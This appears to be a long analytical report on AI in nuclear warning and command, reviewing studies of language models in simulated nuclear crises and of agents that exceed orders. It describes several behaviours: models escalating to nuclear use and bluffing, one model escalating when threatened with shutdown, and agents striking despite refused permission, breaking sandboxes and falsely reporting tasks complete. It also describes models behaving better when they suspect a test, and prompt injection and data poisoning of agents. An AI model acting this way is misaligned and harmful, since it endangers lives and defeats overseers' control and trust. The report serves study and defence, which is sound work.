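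### Where the saved minutes go

Faster analysis ought to give leaders more time to decide, because the missiles' flight time sets the deadline. If software cuts a four-minute assessment to one minute, the president should get three more minutes, a large addition to the seven or so in Blair's timeline. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, once took a night-time call warning of 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when he heard that other warning systems showed nothing. The date of that call is disputed. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* reports that Brzezinski's military aide, William Odom, also received a false report of a missile from a submarine off Oregon, and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

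But the president may never get those minutes. Officers could use the faster assessment to call the president earlier, before the radars can detect anything, and the president would have longer to consider weaker evidence. Planners could cut the staff and voice checks that the software seems to make unnecessary. A rival that expects a faster American response may also speed up its own. Podvig (2006) argues in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that launch on warning already forces procedures to favour a quick response and leaves leaders with no choice but to rely on information from the warning system.

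Many crises have no half-hour deadline. Leaders in the Cuban missile crisis had days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 round table at which one panellist said that delay can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human channels are slow. Software that produces a new assessment and new strike options every few minutes could push leaders to decide faster than the situation requires. This seems a more serious worry than losing a minute or two during a missile's flight, because the haste would be entirely self-inflicted.

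### The case that AI reduces nuclear risk

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work on strategic stability for the Joint Staff, makes the opposing case in a paper for the same round table. Missile warning is already highly automated and depends on combining many kinds of data quickly, which AI does well. A program could compare infrared and radar readings with earlier launches and with intelligence on how ready the other side's forces are. Long accepts that AI could raise a false alarm but thinks the risk is probably modest compared with that of the existing system, though he gives no figures.

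The history partly supports him. NORAD responded to the June 1980 alarm mainly by adding software that checked whether each outgoing message matched the data behind it. The 1983 alarm resulted from the relative positions of the sun and the satellite, and a program that tracked them could have flagged the problem within a second, while Petrov had to rely on a hunch. People are also not an especially reliable safeguard, since the next officer on shift might have decided differently.

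Better data fusion could also reveal things that separate systems miss. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Operators previously couldn't see the whole picture because the data was in separate systems. But separate systems also exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980, so combining the data is safest when operators can still check each source separately. Long's suggestion of adding intelligence to the assessment carries a similar risk. If an officer has read the same intelligence and raises the odds again because of it, one report is counted twice.

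AI might make launch on warning less necessary. Long thinks AI could find new routes for messages after an attack has broken the usual ones. The silos would still be vulnerable, but a president who trusted those routes would be less afraid of losing contact with the forces, and could wait for the first explosion or for proof that there would be none.

Podvig (2006) judged that proposals to repair Russia's decaying early-warning system were more likely to raise the risk of an accidental launch than to lower it, though people on nearly every side of the debate supported them. A plausible reason is that leaders would trust a better system more. The danger depends on both how often false alarms occur and how likely leaders are to act on one. If a new system produces a tenth as many false alarms, but leaders are twenty times as likely to act on each one, the danger doubles. Petrov doubted his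 satellites partly because they were new and unproven, and he might have believed them after ten years without an error.

### What each side would need to show

Supporters of using AI in warning systems need evidence about rare errors, which is very hard to get. To be 95 per cent confident that a system gives no more than one false alarm in 10,000 days, testers would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Replaying old sensor recordings is faster, but those contain only surprises that have already happened. GAO's auditors concluded in 1981 that no system could cover every exception. Supporters would also have to show that assessments stay independent when agents handle them, and that the president gets the time saved.

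A good record in other uses is not enough, because it can end quickly. Long wrote that machine learning had produced no risky results in processing the satellite images behind American targeting, and that it might prevent errors like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Within weeks, American missiles hit the school in Minab, though it is still unclear how much AI was to blame.

Critics often compare AI with a perfect system, when the relevant comparison is with the one that produced 147 calls about possible attacks in 18 months. They would also need to show that crews working with AI dismiss fewer false alarms than crews without it, or that models from different suppliers make the same mistakes on the same data. Experiments could test both claims. The Federation of American Scientists recommends such tests, covering false alarms, deliberate manipulation, and the performance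 of people and AI together. Shanahan doubts that any simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so he wants to err on the side of caution.

One safeguard can be adopted before the results are in. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. After that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's processed data with data directly from the sensors. The same rule would work with AI agents, as long as at least one feed reaches the officer without passing through a model.

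## How language models behave in simulated crises

An officer who has checked the raw sensor feed may still ask a language model what to recommend. Since 2024, researchers have studied what models advise by giving them a country to lead in a simulated crisis and recording their choices. The models often threaten a nuclear attack and sometimes carry one out. How often they do so depends so much on the game's rules and the wording of the instructions that the rate in one game is a poor guide to their behavior elsewhere. There is firmer evidence of another problem, which is that the same model often gives a different answer when asked the same question again.

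### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the game that much later work copies or responds to. Eight "nation agents", all run by the same language model, each had a history and a set of aims. On each of 14 simulated days, every agent chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. A language model then summarised the day's events, and the next day began from that summary. The researchers tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base), Meta's Llama 2 Chat and Anthropic's Claude 2.0, running each model ten times in each of three opening situations.

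All five models escalated, often suddenly and in no predictable pattern. They tended to get into arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer.

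In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame that had no nuclear options. Two 2026 papers describe the results differently. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, says only that the models' responses could be more aggressive and that they shifted with changes to the scenario, which is closer to the original paper's wording.

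### Payne's 21 nuclear crisis games

In the most detailed experiment published so far, Payne, a professor at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

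Every turn had the same steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own judgment.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a move in public and chose a move in private. The two could differ.
4. The program revealed both moves at once and shifted territory towards the side that had escalated further.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models could not see the score assigned to each action, which ranged from −95 to 1,000. A side won outright if its territorial lead reached five points; otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with one up to three steps higher, and told only the side that had made the original move.

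In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side took an action that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use or worse, and in 16 at least one side went as far as threatening the enemy's cities.

| Model (14 games each) | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat to cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
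| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war, shown in the last column, occurred three times, but Gemini chose it only once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose lesser actions, a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule raised both to the maximum. Some of the paper's footnotes attribute the choice of all-out war to GPT-5.2, but the main text explicitly attributes it to accidents.

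The widely quoted figure of 95 per cent of games with tactical nuclear use may also be slightly too high. It counts every action scored at 450 or more, including two that are only threats, and Payne notes three occasions on which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The announcement from King's College London describes the 95 per cent as models "threatening nuclear strikes", which understates how common threats were, because at least one side made nuclear signals in every game.

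No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move they made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

### Bluffs and deadlines

At the lower levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At the middle levels, which involved nuclear weapons, it did more than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements in about three-quarters of all turns, and otherwise it tended to do less than it had said. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and when they didn't, it did more than it had said about as often as it did less.

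Payne reads this as deliberate deception. But the game invites bluffing, since players choose a public signal and a private action separately. Deceiving an enemy in a game also differs from deceiving one's own operators. Gemini explained its erratic play as a strategy ("My reputation for unpredictability is a tool"), but the brief for one of the two leaders had already described him as unpredictable. Payne answers that each model kept its style whichever leader it played.

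One of Payne's most striking examples is weaker than it first looks. Late in a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 made a nuclear threat but then attacked only with conventional forces. On the next turn, when Gemini expected a conventional assault, all-out nuclear war followed. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint. But on that turn GPT-5.2 announced several tactical nuclear strikes and chose exactly those, and the game's accident rule escalated them to all-out war.

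GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is better supported. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. It lost all four of the no-deadline games it played against the other models and won six of the eight with a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover" and ordered a tactical nuclear strike, which won the game.

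The gap is too large to be chance, but the deadline may not be the only cause. The games with deadlines also used different stories, some of them much more frightening. In one, the players were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. But he reports that GPT-5.2 had de-escalated in earlier rounds of that scenario, when no deadline was enforced, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered.

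That scenario also comes closest to a false warning of any in these experiments. Intelligence agencies report "with high confidence" that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack, but another part of the leader's brief rates the same intelligence as moderate, with significant gaps. Claude, playing against Gemini, noted the lower rating, reasoned that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to avoid, and opened by pulling its forces back. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, ordered an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn. These are single games, but they show that a model's decision could depend heavily on which part of a briefing it picks up.

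### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Long games take a lot of resources to repeat, so Payne has only a handful of results for each condition. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, instead built a benchmark of short questions that they could ask hundreds of thousands of times. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) says that AI should not make nuclear decisions at all, but that it is worth testing because models may shape the assessments and options that leaders see.

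Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The other 75 are divided equally among arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country in the leading role and adding sentences that raise the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options randomly reordered each time, which gave about 380,000 answers.

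Each escalation question has five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. No option counts as correct. The main measure is the share of answers that are either of the two nuclear options, averaged so that each scenario counts equally.

That share ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, from another Chinese developer. Almost all of it was threats. Every model chose actual nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose both no escalation (58 per cent) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model.

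A model's ranking on escalation is a poor guide to its other advice. Gemini was the most likely to choose no escalation in a crisis, but both it and GLM rejected arms control agreements about 70 per cent of the time. All eight models advised against building nuclear weapons almost every time.

The most important result for command is that models answered identical escalation questions inconsistently. Across five runs of the same question, a model's answers all agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

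| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

DeepSeek chose nuclear options more often than most of the other models, but 78 per cent of those answers came from questions on which it also gave a non-nuclear answer. Its high rate seems to reflect inconsistent answers more than a steady preference for nuclear options.

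### How much the wording matters

The country in the leading role had a large effect. Across all eight models, the nuclear share averaged 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference may reflect the states' nuclear doctrines rather than bias, since the models sometimes cited those doctrines, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Pressure had less effect. Telling the models that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

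Wording mattered much more in other experiments. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest with an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics, and stated that the leadership expected to win. The state was losing, level or already winning in the three versions of the scenario, and launching always guaranteed victory. Touchent ran each version 30 times per language.

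GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash launched in most runs, whatever the language. The Claude models launched less often, especially in Japanese. When its side was already winning and a launch was pointless, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53 per cent in English to 13 per cent in Japanese.

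Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. Given an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The 93 per cent is also alarming because the original English prompt had produced 40 per cent, and the only addition was an instruction to think through and write out the analysis in English. A staff officer could easily add such a sentence, hoping for more careful advice.

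The framing of a scenario has similar effects. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland's sovereignty, and all eight escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion.

### Tests on newer models

Most of these models are now out of date. The best evidence on newer ones comes from *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), which tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3. Each rated from 0 to 100 its willingness to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. Five factors varied between low and high: the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average answer was 21. For 17 of the 20 models, the chance of success influenced the answer more than any other factor, including civilian deaths.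 The question didn't mention nuclear weapons.

Fitoussi (2026) tested newer models in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal experiment on a personal blog. In one scenario, a strike would save 1,000 of the leader's own civilians and kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, and in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian or Chinese. Its explanations never mentioned nationality. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker version of this pattern, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not show it.

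In another scenario, an AI had to respond to a minor naval incident. GPT, Claude, Grok, Mistral and Kimi models all de-escalated. Fitoussi then added a sentence saying that parliament would shut the AI down and replace it with diplomats if it de-escalated again. Grok now escalated in 299 of 300 runs, and continued to escalate when the stated risk of war rose from 10 to 60 per cent. The other models almost never changed their answer. A blog test with a few invented scenarios can't establish how these models behave in general, but differences this large are not due to chance. The results also give no sign that the problem has disappeared in newer models.

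### Can better instructions prevent escalation?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used the 14-day game of Rivera and colleagues to test whether a few words can also make a model less aggressive. They deliberately chose a small model with little safety training, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and ran each version ten times. Actions scored from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

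One remedy lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The others added a short passage to the instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | not given | 8% |
| Model must first write about balancing its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
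| Model must first write about how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

The results show that instructions can reduce how much a model escalates, but not that they make it safe. Even with the best instruction, the average escalation score on the final day was still 6.5, down from 11.1. The experiment covered one small model and one peaceful opening situation. It also didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, so a model that always gave way would have scored very well. Instructions can also increase escalation. A planner who adds "the leadership expects to win" may undo the effect of the calming sentence, and nobody has tested which sentence would have the stronger effect on the models that armed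 forces now use.

### From the game to a real crisis

A model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Chupilkin repeated every question with an added sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness to start a war fell from 21 to 7, and all 20 models gave lower scores. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the average fell from 27 to almost zero. On this evidence, a model will look more peaceful in a safety test it recognises than it would otherwise be.

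Calling the exercise a game seems to have the opposite effect. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The absolute rates are therefore unreliable and could be too high or too low. Comparisons within one experiment are mostly still reliable, because the model had the same reasons to suspect a test in both conditions. These include the effects of deadlines, language and country, and the disagreement between identical runs.

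A model would not necessarily be more careful in a real crisis. Staff use wargames to plan for real wars, and a model that has spent months on exercises may mistake a real crisis for another exercise. That would be the opposite of the 1979 alarm, when an exercise looked like an attack.

The rules may also push players towards escalation. In Payne's games, the side that escalated further gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Threats against cities counted for little until one side had used a nuclear weapon, after which they counted in full. All-out nuclear war meant mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. Retreat also carried penalties in the scenarios. In one, allies would defect if the leader backed down. No model made a concession, but that is unsurprising under these rules, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to the models' character.

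*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game that supports the same conclusion. Two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute set their own aims and wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and can't say whether the objective or the free-form moves explain why their results differed from Payne's. A rival explanation for escalation, which they attribute to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, is that models learn from a literature that contains a lot of deterrence theory but few examples of de-escalation.

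GPT-5.2 took part in three of the experiments, and its record supports the case that the rules matter a great deal.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent, in English | Told to win against an opponent that cannot retaliate | Launched in 100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | A nuclear-armed rival; more territory at the deadline wins | Tactical nuclear use or higher in 8 of 8 games |
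| Payne, no deadline | The same rival | Tactical nuclear use or higher in 1 of 6 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options and no winner | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since a model has many chances to escalate in a long game but only one in a single question. Even so, GPT-5.2's character alone can't plausibly explain a range from under 2 to 100 per cent. The results still show that several leading models will use nuclear weapons when the instructions stress winning and the rules reward it. That is serious, even as a conditional finding, because armed forces normally give their staff an objective. The results also still show differences between models under the same rules.

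Limiting models to a fixed list of options seems to be a smaller problem. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of their answers on escalation. Across all four subjects, most of the alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, and only one included a nuclear element.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1, with university students who were given the same briefings and options in four crisis simulations. Both groups chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The models matched the students' choices in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions, but only 16 to 33 per cent of second-round ones. The models' explanations emphasised cooperation and stability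 throughout, even as the actions they chose became harsher.

This objection greatly weakens the case that models are more warlike than people. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players for comparison, results from students may not apply to generals, and the 2024 comparison with experts used old models and involved no nuclear weapons. Real leaders have gone more than 80 years without using nuclear weapons in war, but they faced real consequences, which human and model players in simulations do not.

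Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, adds a problem with games in which a language model also determines what happens next. If that model describes the consequences dramatically, the players may respond to the wording. Rivera and colleagues used a model in that role, whereas Payne used a formula. Matlin concludes that such games are useful for exposing failures but cannot show that a model is safe. That seems right, because one unprovoked launch is a reason to investigate, but even after a hundred peaceful games, a differently worded prompt might still lead to a launch.

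### Why inconsistency is a separate problem

The evidence that models are inconsistent is less vulnerable to these objections. Identical questions contain identical clues that they are a test, so the clues alone shouldn't make the answers differ. The inconsistency also appears when models don't choose from a menu. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let five older models answer in their own words and found that the answers differed in substance, far more than changes of phrasing would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. It is not known how consistent human experts would be on the same questions.

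If a model consistently tends to escalate, testers can measure that tendency and officers can learn to allow for it, as they would with a hawkish adviser. The danger is that every headquarters using the same model would share the tendency, and an enemy with access to the model could discover it.

Inconsistency can't be discounted like that, because it doesn't lean consistently one way. Two headquarters with the same software and data could receive opposite advice. An officer who sees only one answer can't know that the next run would have given a different one, and an officer who dislikes the answer can keep asking until the model gives a preferred one. Inconsistency also makes testing less reliable. If a model recommends nuclear use in one run out of 50, five test runs will miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

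Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable. In Elbaum and Panter's game, it narrowed the range of escalation scores from about 1–12 to about 1–5. But the model may still change its answer when an officer phrases the question differently, and at a low temperature the officer can't see that the decision was close. Running the question many times and showing how the answers divide would be more informative. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this would have shown a split between nuclear and non-nuclear advice on 42 per cent of the benchmark's escalation questions.

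Even if a model gave the same advice on every run, the advice could still be bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on those questions and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often. An officer who gets the same answer from one model five times should count it as one answer, because all five come from the same source.

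## Agents that exceed or subvert their orders

An agent with the necessary tools can act on its own conclusions, whereas bad advice from a language model does harm only if somebody follows it.

Suppose the headquarters agent that shortened "probably fuelled" to "fuelled" now has one login for the system that directs satellites and another for the alert network. It concludes that a launch is likely and moves a satellite to watch the missile brigade. The satellite no longer covers a neighbouring base, so the agent starts a second agent to watch that base by other means. The first agent then alerts two other commands. Each step makes sense given the one before. The logins are genuine, so the receiving systems treat every step as an order from the headquarters. The sequence might take ninety seconds, and the officer might first hear of it when another command telephones to ask what is happening.

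That agent made an honest mistake with too much access. Agents can also fail in four other ways, which need different remedies.

| Failure | The order | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the goal | Reduce false missile alarms | Raises the alarm threshold so far that a real launch would go unreported |
| Using unauthorised means | Find an enemy submarine | Uses another officer's login to redirect a satellite reserved for missile warning |
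| Concealing what it did | Confirm that 40 units have received an order to stand down | Gets 37 replies and reports 40 |
| Being hijacked | Summarise intercepted messages | Follows an instruction that the enemy planted in one of them |

### Misread goals and unauthorised means

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber-security agency, and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In one example, an agent ordered to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates because they require restarts. The agent meets its target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, which the agencies call specification gaming.

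Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) reports that a researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation job on a shared server. The model ended all similar jobs, including those of every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic calls such behaviour reckless, but says the word does not generally imply anything about the model's internal reasoning. It is unclear whether the model misread the request or understood it and chose a forbidden shortcut. A clearer order might prevent a misreading, but probably not a deliberate shortcut. A permission that covered only the researcher's own jobs would have protected the other users' jobs in either case.

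The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a more serious incident in British government testing. The institute was measuring agents' ability to carry out cyber attacks, and had given them internet access so that they had the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, agents went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. It describes the incident as one of several across the sector. The parallel is uncomfortable for armed forces because the agents were supposed to attack, but attacked the wrong targets.

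### The *Nuclear Deployed* experiment

In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents would take a catastrophic action that nobody had asked for, and whether an order would stop them. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and the experiment put these aims in conflict. In the nuclear scenario, the model acted as an autonomous military decision-maker that could launch a nuclear strike.

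One model refused, and the strike rates of the others ranged from 13 to 99 per cent. Stronger reasoning often increased the risk, contrary to the hope that it would help models detect the danger.

The instructions did not ask for a strike, but Xu and colleagues designed the scenario so that the model could win only by launching one. The percentages measure how often a model will choose a catastrophic strike when it is the only way to win. They are a poor guide to how often it would launch one in a crisis that could be resolved in other ways. The results of the wargames with similar rules have much the same limitation.

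The results on permission matter more for command. In further runs, Xu and colleagues either refused permission for the strike or required the agent to get permission first. GPT-4o launched anyway in at most 10 of 1,000 runs. It is somewhat reassuring that the model obeyed at least 99 per cent of the time, even though obeying meant losing. But an agent that disobeys 1 per cent of the time would have a 63 per cent chance of disobeying at least once in 100 such decisions, if the decisions were independent.

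An order not to strike is also a weaker safeguard than a lock that prevents the strike. A missile crew without the unlock codes cannot launch, even if it wants to. In the simulation, the model could still carry out the strike after Xu and colleagues had refused permission, so the only barrier was its tendency to obey.

*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, claims to "empirically prove the existence of catastrophic risks" in autonomous agents. That claim is too strong, since a model may act differently when it can tell that a scenario is fictional. The experiment does show that a verbal prohibition can fail.

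Newer models have superseded all twelve. The newer models that Jensen and colleagues tested almost never chose nuclear use, but they were answering short questions rather than acting as agents under orders, so the permission test is the part most worth repeating.

### Newer models and the sandbox

The most relevant recent results come from tests of whether agents stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often its models used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, the subject of Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026).

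That is a large improvement in five months, though 3.1 per cent is still about one scenario in 32. Ordinary use gives a model fewer opportunities to act this way. For Mythos 5.1, the version in between, Anthropic reports concerning actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. These actions were meant to complete the user's task, and Anthropic found no overtly malicious ones. At that rate, a service with a million outputs a day could still produce up to 100 such actions daily.

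An agent that oversteps to finish its task resembles an overeager subordinate more than a rebel. Military orders could encourage this, because commanders stress the objective and expect subordinates to overcome obstacles. The agent could treat a locked database, or an officer who has not yet given approval, as one of those obstacles.

The test results are also less reassuring if the model suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is a concern because models in Chupilkin's experiment became much less willing to start a war when told they were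 being tested.

Suppose testers run an agent 1,000 times and it suspects a test in 960 of them. Only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If it breaks a rule in 1 per cent of such runs, there is about a two-in-three chance that testers will see no violation in those 40. The improvement from 39 to 3.1 per cent could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or some of each, and one cannot tell which from the two percentages alone.

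### False reports

*DecepEval* (2026), a set of tests for deception by agents, defines deception as behaviour that misrepresents the situation in pursuit of the agent's objectives. By that definition, the "fuelled" note was an error, because it did not help the agent achieve anything. Reporting 40 confirmations after receiving 37 would be deception if the agent did it to make the task look complete.

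An agent's mistaken reports and its false reports that serve a goal both mislead the commander. Mistakes can make the situation look better or worse than it is, and may not recur on a second run, but false reports that serve a goal consistently make the task look finished and the record clean. If an agent hides that three units have not confirmed a stand-down order, it withholds what the commander most needs to know, which is that those units could still be preparing to fire.

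One of the three groups of tests in DecepEval covers agents that use tools and must report the results. Some agents in *Nuclear Deployed* also made false accusations. The joint guidance warns that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities and intentions, for instance to avoid being shut down.

An agent's own operators can also pressure it to deceive. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often followed standing instructions to assert things it knew to be false. A headquarters might tell its agent to project confidence when briefing allies, and the agent could then project the same confidence when reporting to its own commander.

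The remedy is to check the agent's report against a record the agent cannot change. In the stand-down example, the communications system's log would show 37 replies. The agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs, and keeping agents from writing to those logs.

### Hijacking an agent through what it reads

A language model receives its orders and its data as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by putting an instruction into material that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker hides instructions in an email so that an agent monitoring the inbox downloads malicious software.

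Intelligence work is especially exposed to prompt injection, because much of it consists of reading what the enemy writes. An enemy can plant instructions in a message without breaking into the headquarters' network, because the headquarters itself intercepts the message, translates it and gives it to the agent. The enemy could instruct the agent to leave one brigade out of its summary, and the officer reading the summary would see nothing obviously missing.

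In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model so that the model is less accurate or has a bias that suits the attacker. For example, a state that displayed decoys to satellites for years might cause a rival's image classifier to learn the wrong features for missile launchers during training. Poisoned data affects every copy of the model from its first day of use, whereas an injected instruction usually affects only the agents that read it.

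People inside an organisation can also misuse an agent that has more access than they do. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs security patches has broad access to a company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because it has permission to delete the logs, although the insider does not. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The resulting records can look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the action.

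The agencies invented these scenarios to explain the risks, so the scenarios show how an attack could work but not how often such attacks succeed against military agents.

### Failures among several agents

Large tasks are often divided among agents, with one planning and others searching for information or carrying out actions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a single agent already combines an unpredictable model with decisions whose effects build on one another, and that the problem grows when several agents interact and none is in charge.

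The joint guidance describes how a minor fault could spread. Agents keep replanning and passing unclear subtasks to one another until they overload the system. Some requests fail, and agents fill the gaps with invented results, which other agents accept as true. One of them then picks a malicious or faulty tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system.

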